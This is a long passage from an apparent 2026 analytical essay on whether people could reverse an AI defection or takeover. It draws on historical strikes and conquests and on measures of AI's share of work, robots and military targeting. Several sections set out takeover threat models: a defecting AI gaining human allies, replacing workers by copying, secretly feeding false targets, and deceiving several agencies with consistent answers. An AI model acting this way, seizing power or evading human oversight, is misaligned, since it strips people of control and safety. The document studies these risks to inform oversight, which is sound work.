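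The strike by American air traffic controllers in August 1981 appeared stronger. All air travel depends on air traffic control, and about 13,000 of the country's roughly 17,000 controllers walked out on 3 August, although the law forbade federal employees to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000 of them.

The government could do this because it had prepared a fallback, a smaller service that enough people already knew how to run. It cut flights and staffed the control rooms with about 3,000 supervisors, some 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work, and several hundred controllers from the armed forces. Within days airlines were flying about three quarters of their usual schedule. Training a full set of new controllers took years, and the union lost long before that was finished.

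Poland had far too many strikers to replace. Solidarity, an independent trade union founded in 1980, had about 10 million members in a country of 36 million. On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski's government declared martial law. It cut the telephone lines, put about 70,000 soldiers and 30,000 police on the streets, and interned thousands of people, including most of the union's leaders. Workers struck at around 200 sites. The government sent riot police to break the strikes. It also placed mines, ports and factories under military discipline, so a worker who refused orders could go to prison. Police shot dead nine miners at the Wujek colliery on 16 December, and the last big strike ended on 28 December.

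Jaruzelski got people back to work but could not make the economy recover. Solidarity survived underground, and new strikes in 1988 pushed the government into talks. The union's candidates won the partly free elections of June 1989. By then the Soviet Union was no longer willing to keep Poland's rulers in power by force.

| | Germany, 1920 | United States, 1981 | Poland, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped work | About 12 million workers, with senior officials refusing orders | About 13,000 controllers | Workers at around 200 sites |
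| Could the government replace them? | No | Yes, for a reduced service | No, but it could force them back |
| Could it hold out? | Only for days, without money or working ministries | Yes, with fewer flights | For years, with a failing economy |
| Did its armed forces obey? | Some did, and most commanders waited | Military controllers took over civilian posts | Yes |
| Outcome | Putsch collapsed in four days | Strike broken within days | Strikes broken in 15 days, government out of power in 1989 |

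The size of the strikes explains little of the difference in outcome. Twelve million strikers defeated Kapp, but Jaruzelski held down a union of 10 million for seven years. Kapp was much more vulnerable to a strike because he was still trying to take over a state and needed its clerks and bankers immediately. Jaruzelski already ran one, with a payroll, prisons and police who were used to taking his orders.

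If AI seized power but still needed human workers, a strike would therefore probably work best in the first few days, when AI would need the crews of power stations and repair shops but would not yet have arranged to replace, pay or threaten them. A strike that began a year later would look more like the Polish one. To strike that early, the crews would need to have agreed beforehand on when to stop work, since AI could cut the telephone lines as Jaruzelski did.

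### A few hundred soldiers and their allies

Sixteenth-century conquests look like the opposite of the slave colonies, because the winners arrived with weapons and did almost none of the work. Kokotajlo uses three of these conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts) to argue that a small AI could take over much of the world without an enormous technological lead.

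Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec Empire had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlán, fell 28 months after he landed. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. Spain took another forty years to gain full control of the region. Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

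Kokotajlo thinks technology was only part of the explanation. Spanish guns and armour were better than what the Aztecs had, but plenty of Spaniards died in battle, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and training in how to use it, would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest to the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes a takeover as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

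Historians give those allies far more weight. Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards were less than 1 per cent of the force that besieged the city. Most of the others were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many had been the empire's subjects. Kokotajlo's own figures for the final assault are similar, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors.

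The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without Native allies, and that no group mattered more than the Tlaxcaltecs, whose state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food, and a safe place to retreat to. Cortés therefore did have the support of a large economy, which belonged to his allies.

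Tlaxcala had earlier nearly destroyed Cortés. According to Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, its army fought the Spaniards in September 1519 until only about 250 of them were left, with ten horses, all wounded. Hassig thinks the Spaniards would inevitably have lost if the fighting had gone on. But Tlaxcala's four rulers disagreed about what to do, and the general, Xicotencatl, had a powerful rival among them. When he ignored four orders to stop fighting, the rulers told his soldiers not to obey him. Some of them left, and he gave in.

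Cortés's allies could leave too. On 30 June 1521, during the siege, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, and tens of thousands of allied warriors went home. Restall says they returned in large numbers in July, when hunger and disease had weakened the city.

The number of Spanish weapons was thus a poor measure of how much force Cortés could use. Kokotajlo puts the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in numbers, although very few of the fighters were Spaniards. AI's coercive share could likewise be close to zero on the day it defects and grow over the following months as governments and factions make deals with it.

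Those allies may have badly misjudged what they were agreeing to. Carballo explains that states in the region usually taxed the peoples they conquered and left them to run their own affairs, and the Tlaxcaltecs had no reason to expect anything else. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* reports his view that they probably saw the Spaniards as one more power they could use. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but Spain imposed its rule on the wider region.

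The conquest was also slower than the fall of the capital suggests. Restall notes that the thousand Spaniards there when the siege ended were very far from controlling Mexico, and that campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. A united opposition might still have driven them out during much of that time, so even five centuries later it is hard to date when the conquest became irreversible.

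Disease is the other main correction to Kokotajlo's account. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the AI Impacts essay, argued that disease explained most of the Spanish success in the Americas. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but dropped that limit after reading three long histories.

The evidence from Mexico suggests he should have kept it. Smallpox arrived with a second Spanish expedition in spring 1520 and reached the capital that autumn. The historian Francis Brooks has argued that the epidemic was mild. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, checked Brooks's sources against many others and concluded that the epidemic killed a much larger fraction of people than smallpox did in Europe, though less than half.

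The epidemic killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler whose forces had driven the Spaniards out of the capital that summer. He had reigned for eighty days. New Aztec rulers normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by making war on them, but his young successor had no time to do so before Cortés began winning the towns over one by one. The epidemic also killed some of Cortés's allies, but it did the most damage to the Aztec empire because the empire depended on its ruler's authority.

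Afonso's campaign is better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, since neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. But he seized ports that Indian Ocean trade had to pass through instead of trying to conquer the empires around the ocean, so he needed far fewer soldiers. AIs might similarly gain leverage over people by seizing a few power stations, chip factories or data centres.

### How far the comparison holds

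Strikers can live for a while on savings and stored food, but AI needs a constant supply of electricity. People could switch off unarmed AI like Norland's within hours, whereas Jamaica's planters needed troops to put down Sharpe's followers. But if AI ran the ports and food depots, human strikers might run out of food before AI ran out of spare parts.

Rulers also depend on soldiers, and often fall when those soldiers stop obeying. Jaruzelski used riot police for the most violent work, and Tlaxcala's rulers stopped a war by telling soldiers to ignore their general. AI weapons, however, might not refuse to shoot strikers. These weapons would threaten defecting AIs as much as disloyal soldiers threaten a government only if people could still change their instructions, or if the weapons ran on separate systems that did not all defect.

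Copying weakens strikes further. The American government needed years to train new controllers, but once one AI system had learned the job, AI could make as many copies of it as its computers could run. The civil servants who ignored Kapp would have had no effect on AI that could run the ministries by itself. Copying could also help people, if they had kept an older model they could still trust and had the computers to run it.

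Disease favoured the rebels in Saint-Domingue and the invaders in Mexico. In a conflict with AI, it would affect only people, so an epidemic during a defection would weaken the human side even if AI had not caused it.

These cases can't show how often work defeats force, because they are not a random sample. The three strikes appear here because their outcomes differed. Kokotajlo began with Cortés and Pizarro because they were the most extreme examples he knew, then looked for a third conqueror from the same period. He argues that three such successes from one small region can't be a coincidence, but they weren't independent either, since he thinks Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. In his talk he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little, and ended in starvation or something similar. Estimating the odds would require a list of every attempted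 revolt, strike and invasion, including those that failed too early to leave much of a record.

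## How much work, machinery and force AI controls in 2026

No statistical office publishes AI's share of a country's work, machines or weapons. Software companies, robot makers and reporters publish figures that approximate each share, so we can at least ask where real countries stand between Norland and Sudland. The figures for work are the most plentiful and by far the highest, and there are almost none for weapons.

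### Who writes the code

AI's share of the work is best documented in software. As of September 2026, AI made 91.3 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but 88.1 per cent of changes still needed people. Both figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) explains that a change counts as fully autonomous if people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions before merging it into the shared code. Only 11.9 per cent of changes met that test. For the rest, researchers set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote core parts themselves.

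Three rounds is a rough threshold. A change would fall on the human side if an engineer typed "carry on" three times, but not if the engineer threw out the AI's whole plan in one message. The count also treats all changes alike. If AI handled routine repairs by itself while people steered whatever affects how the lab trains its models, the 11.9 per cent would contain little that matters for control. The 88.1 per cent is fairly encouraging for reversal, because it suggests that plenty of people at the lab still know the code, as they would need to if they had to work on it without AI.

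AI could also do most of the work without speeding it up much. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be accurate if AI writes most of the code while something else limits the pace. Huxiu points to training runs that take months and data centres that take years to build. Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links would lead us to expect AI to do a large share of the tasks but have a modest effect on output.

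Other companies' percentages aren't comparable because, as TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes, companies count in different ways. Google reported that AI generated 25 per cent of new code across the whole company in 2024. In 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put AI's share at 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some projects. Meta wanted AI agents to assist with 55 per cent of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, and a change might count even if an engineer wrote nearly all of it.

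These counts don't show who decided what to write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which puts Claude's share of the company's code above 80 per cent in May 2026, describes how employees move from set tasks to open ones. A new engineer might fix a broken export button. A more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and decides how to investigate. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on. A company where AI wrote all the code but people made all the senior decisions would be much easier to take back than one where AI wrote half the code and chose the projects.

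### Hours, conversations and jobs

Anthropic has also counted working hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. If every hour counts equally, AI's share of the work is 6/7, or 86 per cent. But an employee can run several agents at once, and an hour an agent spends on four approaches it abandons counts as much as an hour in which it finishes a contract.

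The same study found that human attention limited the agents' output. Even employees outside the technical teams would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so people build tools to monitor the agents instead. People who can't read everything they are responsible for may approve things for the same reason as the benefits clerk with 300 claims a day. The share of the week this reading would take seems a better warning sign than the six-to-one ratio, because it measures how much effective control employees could lose at a company where they all keep the formal right to stop an agent.

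Another approach is to count conversations with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people in hundreds of occupations use Claude, and whether they work with it or delegate tasks to it. Such data show what people use AI for, but not how much of the work AI does. In November Anthropic published a study of 207,049 research sessions. *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of the Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic estimated that researchers spent 27.6 per cent of their time on data analysis.

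None of those three percentages measures what fraction of data analysis AI performs. The 33.7 per cent would be the same whether every researcher opened Claude once a month or kept it running all day. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results, so heavy use of AI for a task isn't a reliable sign that the task is a bottleneck.

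Surveys of firms count adopters, which shows how widely AI has spread but not how much any firm depends on it. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. A bakery that had a chatbot write one advertisement can answer yes, and so can an insurer whose claims department would close without AI.

Interviews come closer to measuring dependence on AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. The companies are all Anthropic's customers, so the results can't be generalised to a whole economy. But if the pattern were general, it would make going back to working without AI harder, because a firm that stops hiring may not notice that it is short of experts until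 the last ones retire. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic itself has been giving a smaller share of its new jobs to junior technical staff.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tested whether AI agents could complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animated videos, to a standard a client would accept. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is probably badly out of date. The method is still useful because it tests whether AI could do a job without help, which usage data can't show. It doesn't show how many such jobs people have handed over to AI.

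### Why the figures don't add up to a share of GDP

It would be convenient to combine all this into one work share. The trouble begins with what each percentage is a percentage of. Imagine a country where programmers earn 4 per cent of all wages, spend 30 per cent of their time writing code, and leave 90 per cent of that writing to AI. AI then does work that used to earn

0.04 × 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 0.011,

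or about 1.1 per cent of the country's wages. A headline figure of 90 per cent has turned into a work share of about 1 per cent. As with the imaginary translators, AI's share in money would be smaller still if it charged less than people had.

Adding figures from different sources would also count the same work several times. One afternoon's programming could appear as a code change, six hours of agent time, a Claude session and a firm's "yes" in a survey.

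National accounts offer no rule for dividing work that people and AI do together, so even with perfect records somebody would have to decide how to do it. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models the American economy of 2030, treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI leaves some unchanged, automates some, augments others and creates new ones. An automated task clearly counts as AI's work, but an augmented task could be counted in different ways. If a nurse with an AI assistant writes up a patient's notes in ten minutes instead of thirty, one could credit AI with two thirds of the task, because it saved two thirds of the time, or with none of it, because the nurse is still doing the job.

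To judge whether people could reverse a defection, we would need to know what fraction of essentials they could produce without AI, and we can't infer that from a figure for code.

### Five million robots

Robots are easier to count than tasks. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 9 per cent more than in 2024 and over twice as many as in 2018. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation, a trade body, gathers sales data from nearly all suppliers, but it describes its figure for robots in operation as an estimate.

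The figures also give a rough idea of how fast robots wear out or become obsolete. A 9 per cent rise means about 410,000 more robots than in 2024, so factories must have retired around 190,000, or 4 per cent of the earlier stock. Factories would probably lose robots much faster if the people who maintain their robots left. The federation expects annual installations to grow by about 7 per cent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That is far slower than in Binder's calculation of what an economy of self-building robots could do, where output doubled every year.

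The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that moves in at least three axes. The definition doesn't include AI, so an arm that has made the same weld for ten years counts the same as one that uses AI to work out how to pick up a part. The federation thinks robots that use AI to work independently are becoming more common, according to The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026), but the five million robots include both kinds.

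The federation also publishes robot density, its closest figure to a share of machinery. Factories worldwide have 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 workers. Germany has 469 per 10,000, and South Korea has 1,066, or about one for every nine workers. But this compares robots with workers rather than with other machines. The world's five million robots equal less than half of one per cent of its motor vehicles, which number well over a billion. Their share of all machines would be smaller still, since that count would include every pump, crane and substation.

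### Which machines could AI redirect?

Every industrial robot is reprogrammable, so an AI that broke into a car plant's controllers could move the arms, but it would have trouble getting them to do anything useful. A welding arm is fixed to the floor, holds a welding torch, and depends on a conveyor to bring it car doors. An AI could use it to stop the line or wreck some doors, but not to repair a cooling pump. Most of the five million robots would therefore give a defecting AI some ability to disrupt production but very little to keep itself running.

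Mobile robots would be somewhat more useful to AI. Companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, and nearly half of them move goods. But a robot cart that can carry a pump to a broken machine can't install it. That job calls for a robot with arms and either legs or wheels, and counts of such robots differ enormously.

The federation's release, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments at over 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97 per cent of the world total. At that rate, a full year's shipments would be more than eleven times the federation's 2025 figure. The federation includes only robots over 140 centimetres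 tall that their makers intend for commercial or professional use outside research and entertainment, so smaller robots and machines for laboratories, shows and classrooms might account for much of the gap.

The difference matters to the debate between Lee and Cotra, in which Lee doubts that the number of useful humanoids has started doubling. The Chinese report treats its shipment figure as evidence that robots have entered full rollout, but shipments don't measure what the robots did once they arrived. The federation's view is closer to Lee's. It says most uses remain specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely, and it sees no strong business case yet, particularly in factories.

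A robot that a person steers from another room doesn't count toward AI's physical share, but it already has the motors, cameras and network connection that AI would use. If AI learned to do the operator's part, the robot would count once somebody installed the software. Binder's evidence about remote manipulators and split hooks suggests that this could happen with fairly crude machines.

A result from November 2026 shows how far AI has got in doing the operator's work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's robot models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That is impressive on a real line, but a robot packing one part a minute would still fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and a hundred such robots would together fail about four times a minute. Unless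 the robots could correct their own mistakes, people would have to be there to do it, and those people could stop working.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested general-purpose language models instead. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. That is lower than the car plant score, but it may matter more for a joint defection, because people already use Astra to write code and answer questions. If a general-purpose model can operate a humanoid at all, the models used in offices could potentially operate any robots they can reach. Ten tasks are limited evidence, though, and simulated joints don't wear out as real ones do.

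Driverless taxis are further along, since they already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In December 2025 the American company Waymo used a software update to recall just over 3,000 of them because some had driven past stopped school buses. Whoever controls the updates can change how the whole fleet drives, which would also be useful in a defection. A taxi that needs a person to plug it in at night wouldn't count towards the physical share on a strict reading, but it could still block many roads before its battery ran out.

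### Finding targets, recommending strikes and firing

Nobody publishes a count of the weapons AI would control in a defection, but one can look at how AI takes part in attacks. It can find possible targets, recommend which to strike, or attack by itself. AI that does only one of these may have far less control than AI that does all of them.

AI can help locate military forces without controlling any weapons. Jing'an, a Chinese firm, says it compared huge amounts of ship and flight data between the end of January and early February 2026 and located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft. US officials and former analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they doubted such firms could penetrate stealth communications, but still found their rise worrying. Jing'an commands no ships or missiles, so its software adds nothing to AI's coercive share. But a defecting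 AI could search the same public data to learn roughly where its opponents were.

AI comes much closer to using force when it recommends strikes. The United States struck 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, 28 February 2026, with help from Maven, Palantir's command-and-control system. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that one was an elementary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. The likely cause was outdated data, and Maven's part in the mistake is still unclear. The Decoder reports that the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note that one was a school. *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Claude also helped with the strikes, hours after President Trump had announced that the government would stop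 using Anthropic's tools.

Twenty reviewers who each worked twelve hours that day would have had about 14 minutes to check each of the 1,000 targets. But planners can check the targets of an opening attack for weeks beforehand, so the number struck in a day doesn't prove that the checks were rushed. Time becomes short later in a war, when new targets keep arriving. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not amount to control, because AI increasingly identifies and recommends the targets and leaves people less time to intervene.

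Keating cites an older example from the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which reported that early in the Gaza war soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets chosen by an AI system called Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Human review doesn't reduce that error rate if the reviewer approves every target.

There may also be too few people left who could do targeting without AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led early Pentagon work on AI, thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also says the targeting profession withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. By his account, the skills had faded before AI took over much of the work. Whatever caused the shortage, it would limit an army that had to stop trusting its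 AI and fall back on people.

Weapons that select and attack targets without human approval would most clearly belong in the coercive share, but they are the hardest to document. Warships have carried automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles since around 1980, because sailors can't react fast enough. Whether a drone needs approval to attack may depend on one software setting, which armies don't publish and investigators might not be able to determine from a wreck. Reporting on the Iran war contains a good deal about AI-assisted targeting but much less about attacks without human approval. In the autumn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI. The announcement shows the Pentagon's intentions, but not how many of its weapons can already fire without approval.

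One could count AI's coercive share on 28 February as zero, because people gave the orders, or as up to 1,000 strikes, because AI contributed to them. The right answer depends on whether people would know about a defection. If Maven openly stopped obeying, officers would ignore its recommendations and would not launch the missiles. If it defected secretly, officers might keep firing at the targets it listed, and the higher figure would be closer to the truth.

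### A false report about a Chinese ship

An incident from the same war shows how this might look. In the spring, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept and board it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN in September that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to prepare it. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials found the mistake shortly before the operation. Keating writes that military planes were already in the air, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident "almost started a war".

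The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story rests on four anonymous sources. Keating adds that CNN's account doesn't make clear exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered.

People kept nominal control throughout. The analyst could have rejected the chatbot's answer, any officer who read the report could have asked where it came from, and the commanders could have left the ship alone. Yet for at least some hours, a mistake that AI had helped to make determined where American planes flew. The people formally in charge had lost effective control, and they regained it when somebody rechecked the evidence. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov kept effective control by disbelieving a computer warning that American missiles were on their way.

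The incident could have happened without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, points out that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without explaining where they got them. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier for an analyst to feel confident while seeing much less of where the data came from. If that is right, the incident is an ordinary failure that AI has made more likely and harder to trace. Nothing suggests the chatbot was trying to mislead anybody.

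A system that was trying to deceive would have a large advantage over one careless analyst, because it could give the same false answer to analysts in several agencies, whose reports would then seem to confirm one another. Checking would help only if some of the evidence had never passed through the AI. We know about the Chinese ship because someone caught the error in time. An error that nobody caught would still be in the files as good intelligence, so we can't infer from one incident how common such errors are.

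Counting autonomous weapons would have revealed nothing unusual on the day the planes took off. We would learn more by tracing a sample of real orders back to the evidence behind them and measuring how much of that evidence a person had checked.

### What the American and Chinese governments wrote down

In 2024 the United States and China jointly declared that AI should have no authority to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice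 of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks contained that agreement.

A written rule that people must take part would have some value, because each government could hold the other to it. But it wouldn't have protected the Chinese ship, since people took part at every stage. The nuclear declaration has the same gap. It bars AI from giving the launch order, but still allows a president to give that order based on a false warning from AI.

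### The nearest figures

| Measure | Nearest current figure | Date | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work share | AI makes 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind; 11.9% of changes need fewer than three rounds of human instruction | September 2026 | Covers one lab and one kind of work, and doesn't show what the lab could do without AI |
| Work share | Six hours of AI agent time per employee hour at Anthropic | August 2026 | An agent's hour may achieve much less or much more than a person's |
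| Physical share | 5 million industrial robots in operation | 2025 | Mixes fixed programs with AI, and leaves out vehicles, pumps and grid equipment |
| Physical share | About 7,000 full-size humanoids sold | 2025 | Many need a human operator, and a Chinese count of a wider group is far higher |
| Physical share | 96% success packing real car parts; 61 of 100 simulated humanoid episodes | November 2026 | Measures skill at a few tasks, not the number of machines AI could run |
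| Coercive share | No public count; 1,000 targets struck in a day with Maven's help | February 2026 | Doesn't show who in effect chose the targets, or which weapons would follow AI in a conflict |

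## What happened when automated systems were suddenly withdrawn

Counts of code changes, robots and targets don't measure how well people would manage if the automation stopped. The nearest evidence comes from cases where automated systems broke down, were attacked or were withdrawn. None of these was a defection and some didn't involve AI, but they show how long recovery can take and who has to do the work.

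### Under 1 per cent of Windows machines

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, and Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and government agencies lost systems they needed. Microsoft attributed the wide damage to the fact that many businesses that use CrowdStrike run critical services. CrowdStrike's software did none of a hospital's work, but the hospital's computers would not start normally while it was broken.

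CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it, but this didn't fix machines that had already crashed. According to GeekWire, the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, a stripped-down way of running Windows, and delete one file. Most crashed machines couldn't receive commands over the network, so somebody had to do this at the keyboard. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed the machine's 48-digit recovery key. If every repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or a 42-hour week for 50,000 technicians. The actual recovery was about that quick, with CrowdStrike's chief executive reporting on 25 July that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows installations were back online.

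Accounts differ on how long the airlines took to recover. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure* (2024) reported that they had largely recovered by the next day, while TechTarget described disruption continuing into the following week. Much of the difference comes from Delta, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-tracking software could not keep up with so many changes. Besides repairing its computers, Delta had to return crews and aircraft to the right cities, and a longer outage would have left it with a bigger backlog.

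Recovery also depended on knowing what to fix. CrowdStrike could tell every customer within hours which file to delete. After a joint defection, people might have no supplier to ask and have to work out for themselves which of thousands of programs they could still trust.

### Closing breakers by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of the software at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to customers. A report by the security training institute SANS and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre says that one company lost 30 substations for three hours and that about 225,000 customers across the three companies lost power.

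Other counts are less reliable. The Conversation repeated an early Ukrainian news report that about half the homes in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, which has 1.4 million people, had no electricity. At three people to a home, that would be over 230,000 homes. This looks too high, because one of the three companies, which serves the area around Kyiv, accounted for about 80,000 of the 225,000 customers cut off, leaving 145,000 for the other two. If each customer account served three people, the attack cut off about 675,000 people, or under 2 per cent of Ukrainians.

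Power returned within one to six hours. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which the design of the Ukrainian grid allowed. Restoring the companies' computer systems took months. People had electricity during that time, but the companies had to run their networks without some of their usual automation.

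The attackers had tried to slow the repair. They wiped workstations, sabotaged backup power supplies and flooded the call centres so that customers could not report the outage. They also corrupted the devices that connected substations to the control centres, which is why staff had to work on site, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE. But the sabotage was limited to software and electronics, and nobody stopped the crews from reaching the substations.

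The attack also shows a weakness of the physical share as a measure. The Ukrainian breakers would have counted as fully automated, yet crews could still work them by hand. A grid with the same physical share but no manual controls, or no crews who knew how to use them, might have stayed dark until engineers rebuilt the computers.

### When the AI service goes down

AI services fail so often that researchers can measure what users do without them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of outages from January 2025 to October 2026. In 2,215 of the 15,600 hours studied, or about 14 per cent, at least one of 17 model developers was having a disruption to its services for programmers that lasted an hour or more.

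Wu compared these outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs compete for small trading profits, for example by buying on one exchange and selling on another. The blockchain records when somebody releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators releasing a new program fell by about a third. It was again a third below normal two days later, probably because programmers had lost time at an earlier stage of their work. By the third day releases seemed to be catching up, but the daily number of operators releasing a program still averaged about 15 per cent below normal over the four days.

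Programs already running kept trading during outages, and arbitrage, the buying and selling across exchanges, stayed at 99 per cent of its normal rate. These programs don't use a language model, because a model takes seconds to answer and other programs would make the trades first, in milliseconds.

So these traders depended on AI to build their programs but not to run them. A work share counts both kinds of dependence together. If AI did the same amount of work at two banks, their work shares would be equal, even if one bank's programmers relied on AI and the other bank used AI to approve each payment. After losing AI, the first bank could probably keep processing payments for some time, until its software needed a repair that nobody could make, while the second would have to stop at once.

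Wu's data can't show which operators used which AI service, or who switched to another during an outage. The average fall of a third therefore includes operators who were unaffected, and those who depended on the failed service may have slowed down much more. The outages were also short, and usually left other companies' models working.

An older, longer withdrawal began in the spring of 2023, when Italy's data protection authority caused OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that researchers found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work soon after the block. The sample was 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, according to a review, *AI and jobs* (2025). Experienced developers became slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging, while beginners did more and better work without ChatGPT. Some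 users may have got round the block, and others may never have used ChatGPT. A block today would probably do much more harm, since ChatGPT could not do a day's programming by itself in 2023.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense spent about seven months in 2026 removing Anthropic's Claude. The contract for Claude was worth $200 million, less than 0.03 per cent of one year's defence budget. But Claude had been part of Maven, the command-and-control system, since 2024, according to a Washington Post report cited in Futurism's *Killer Claude*. The Post's sources said that Maven produced coordinates for missile strikes and ranked the targets by importance. According to Scientific American, Claude itself summarised information and could not fire anything.

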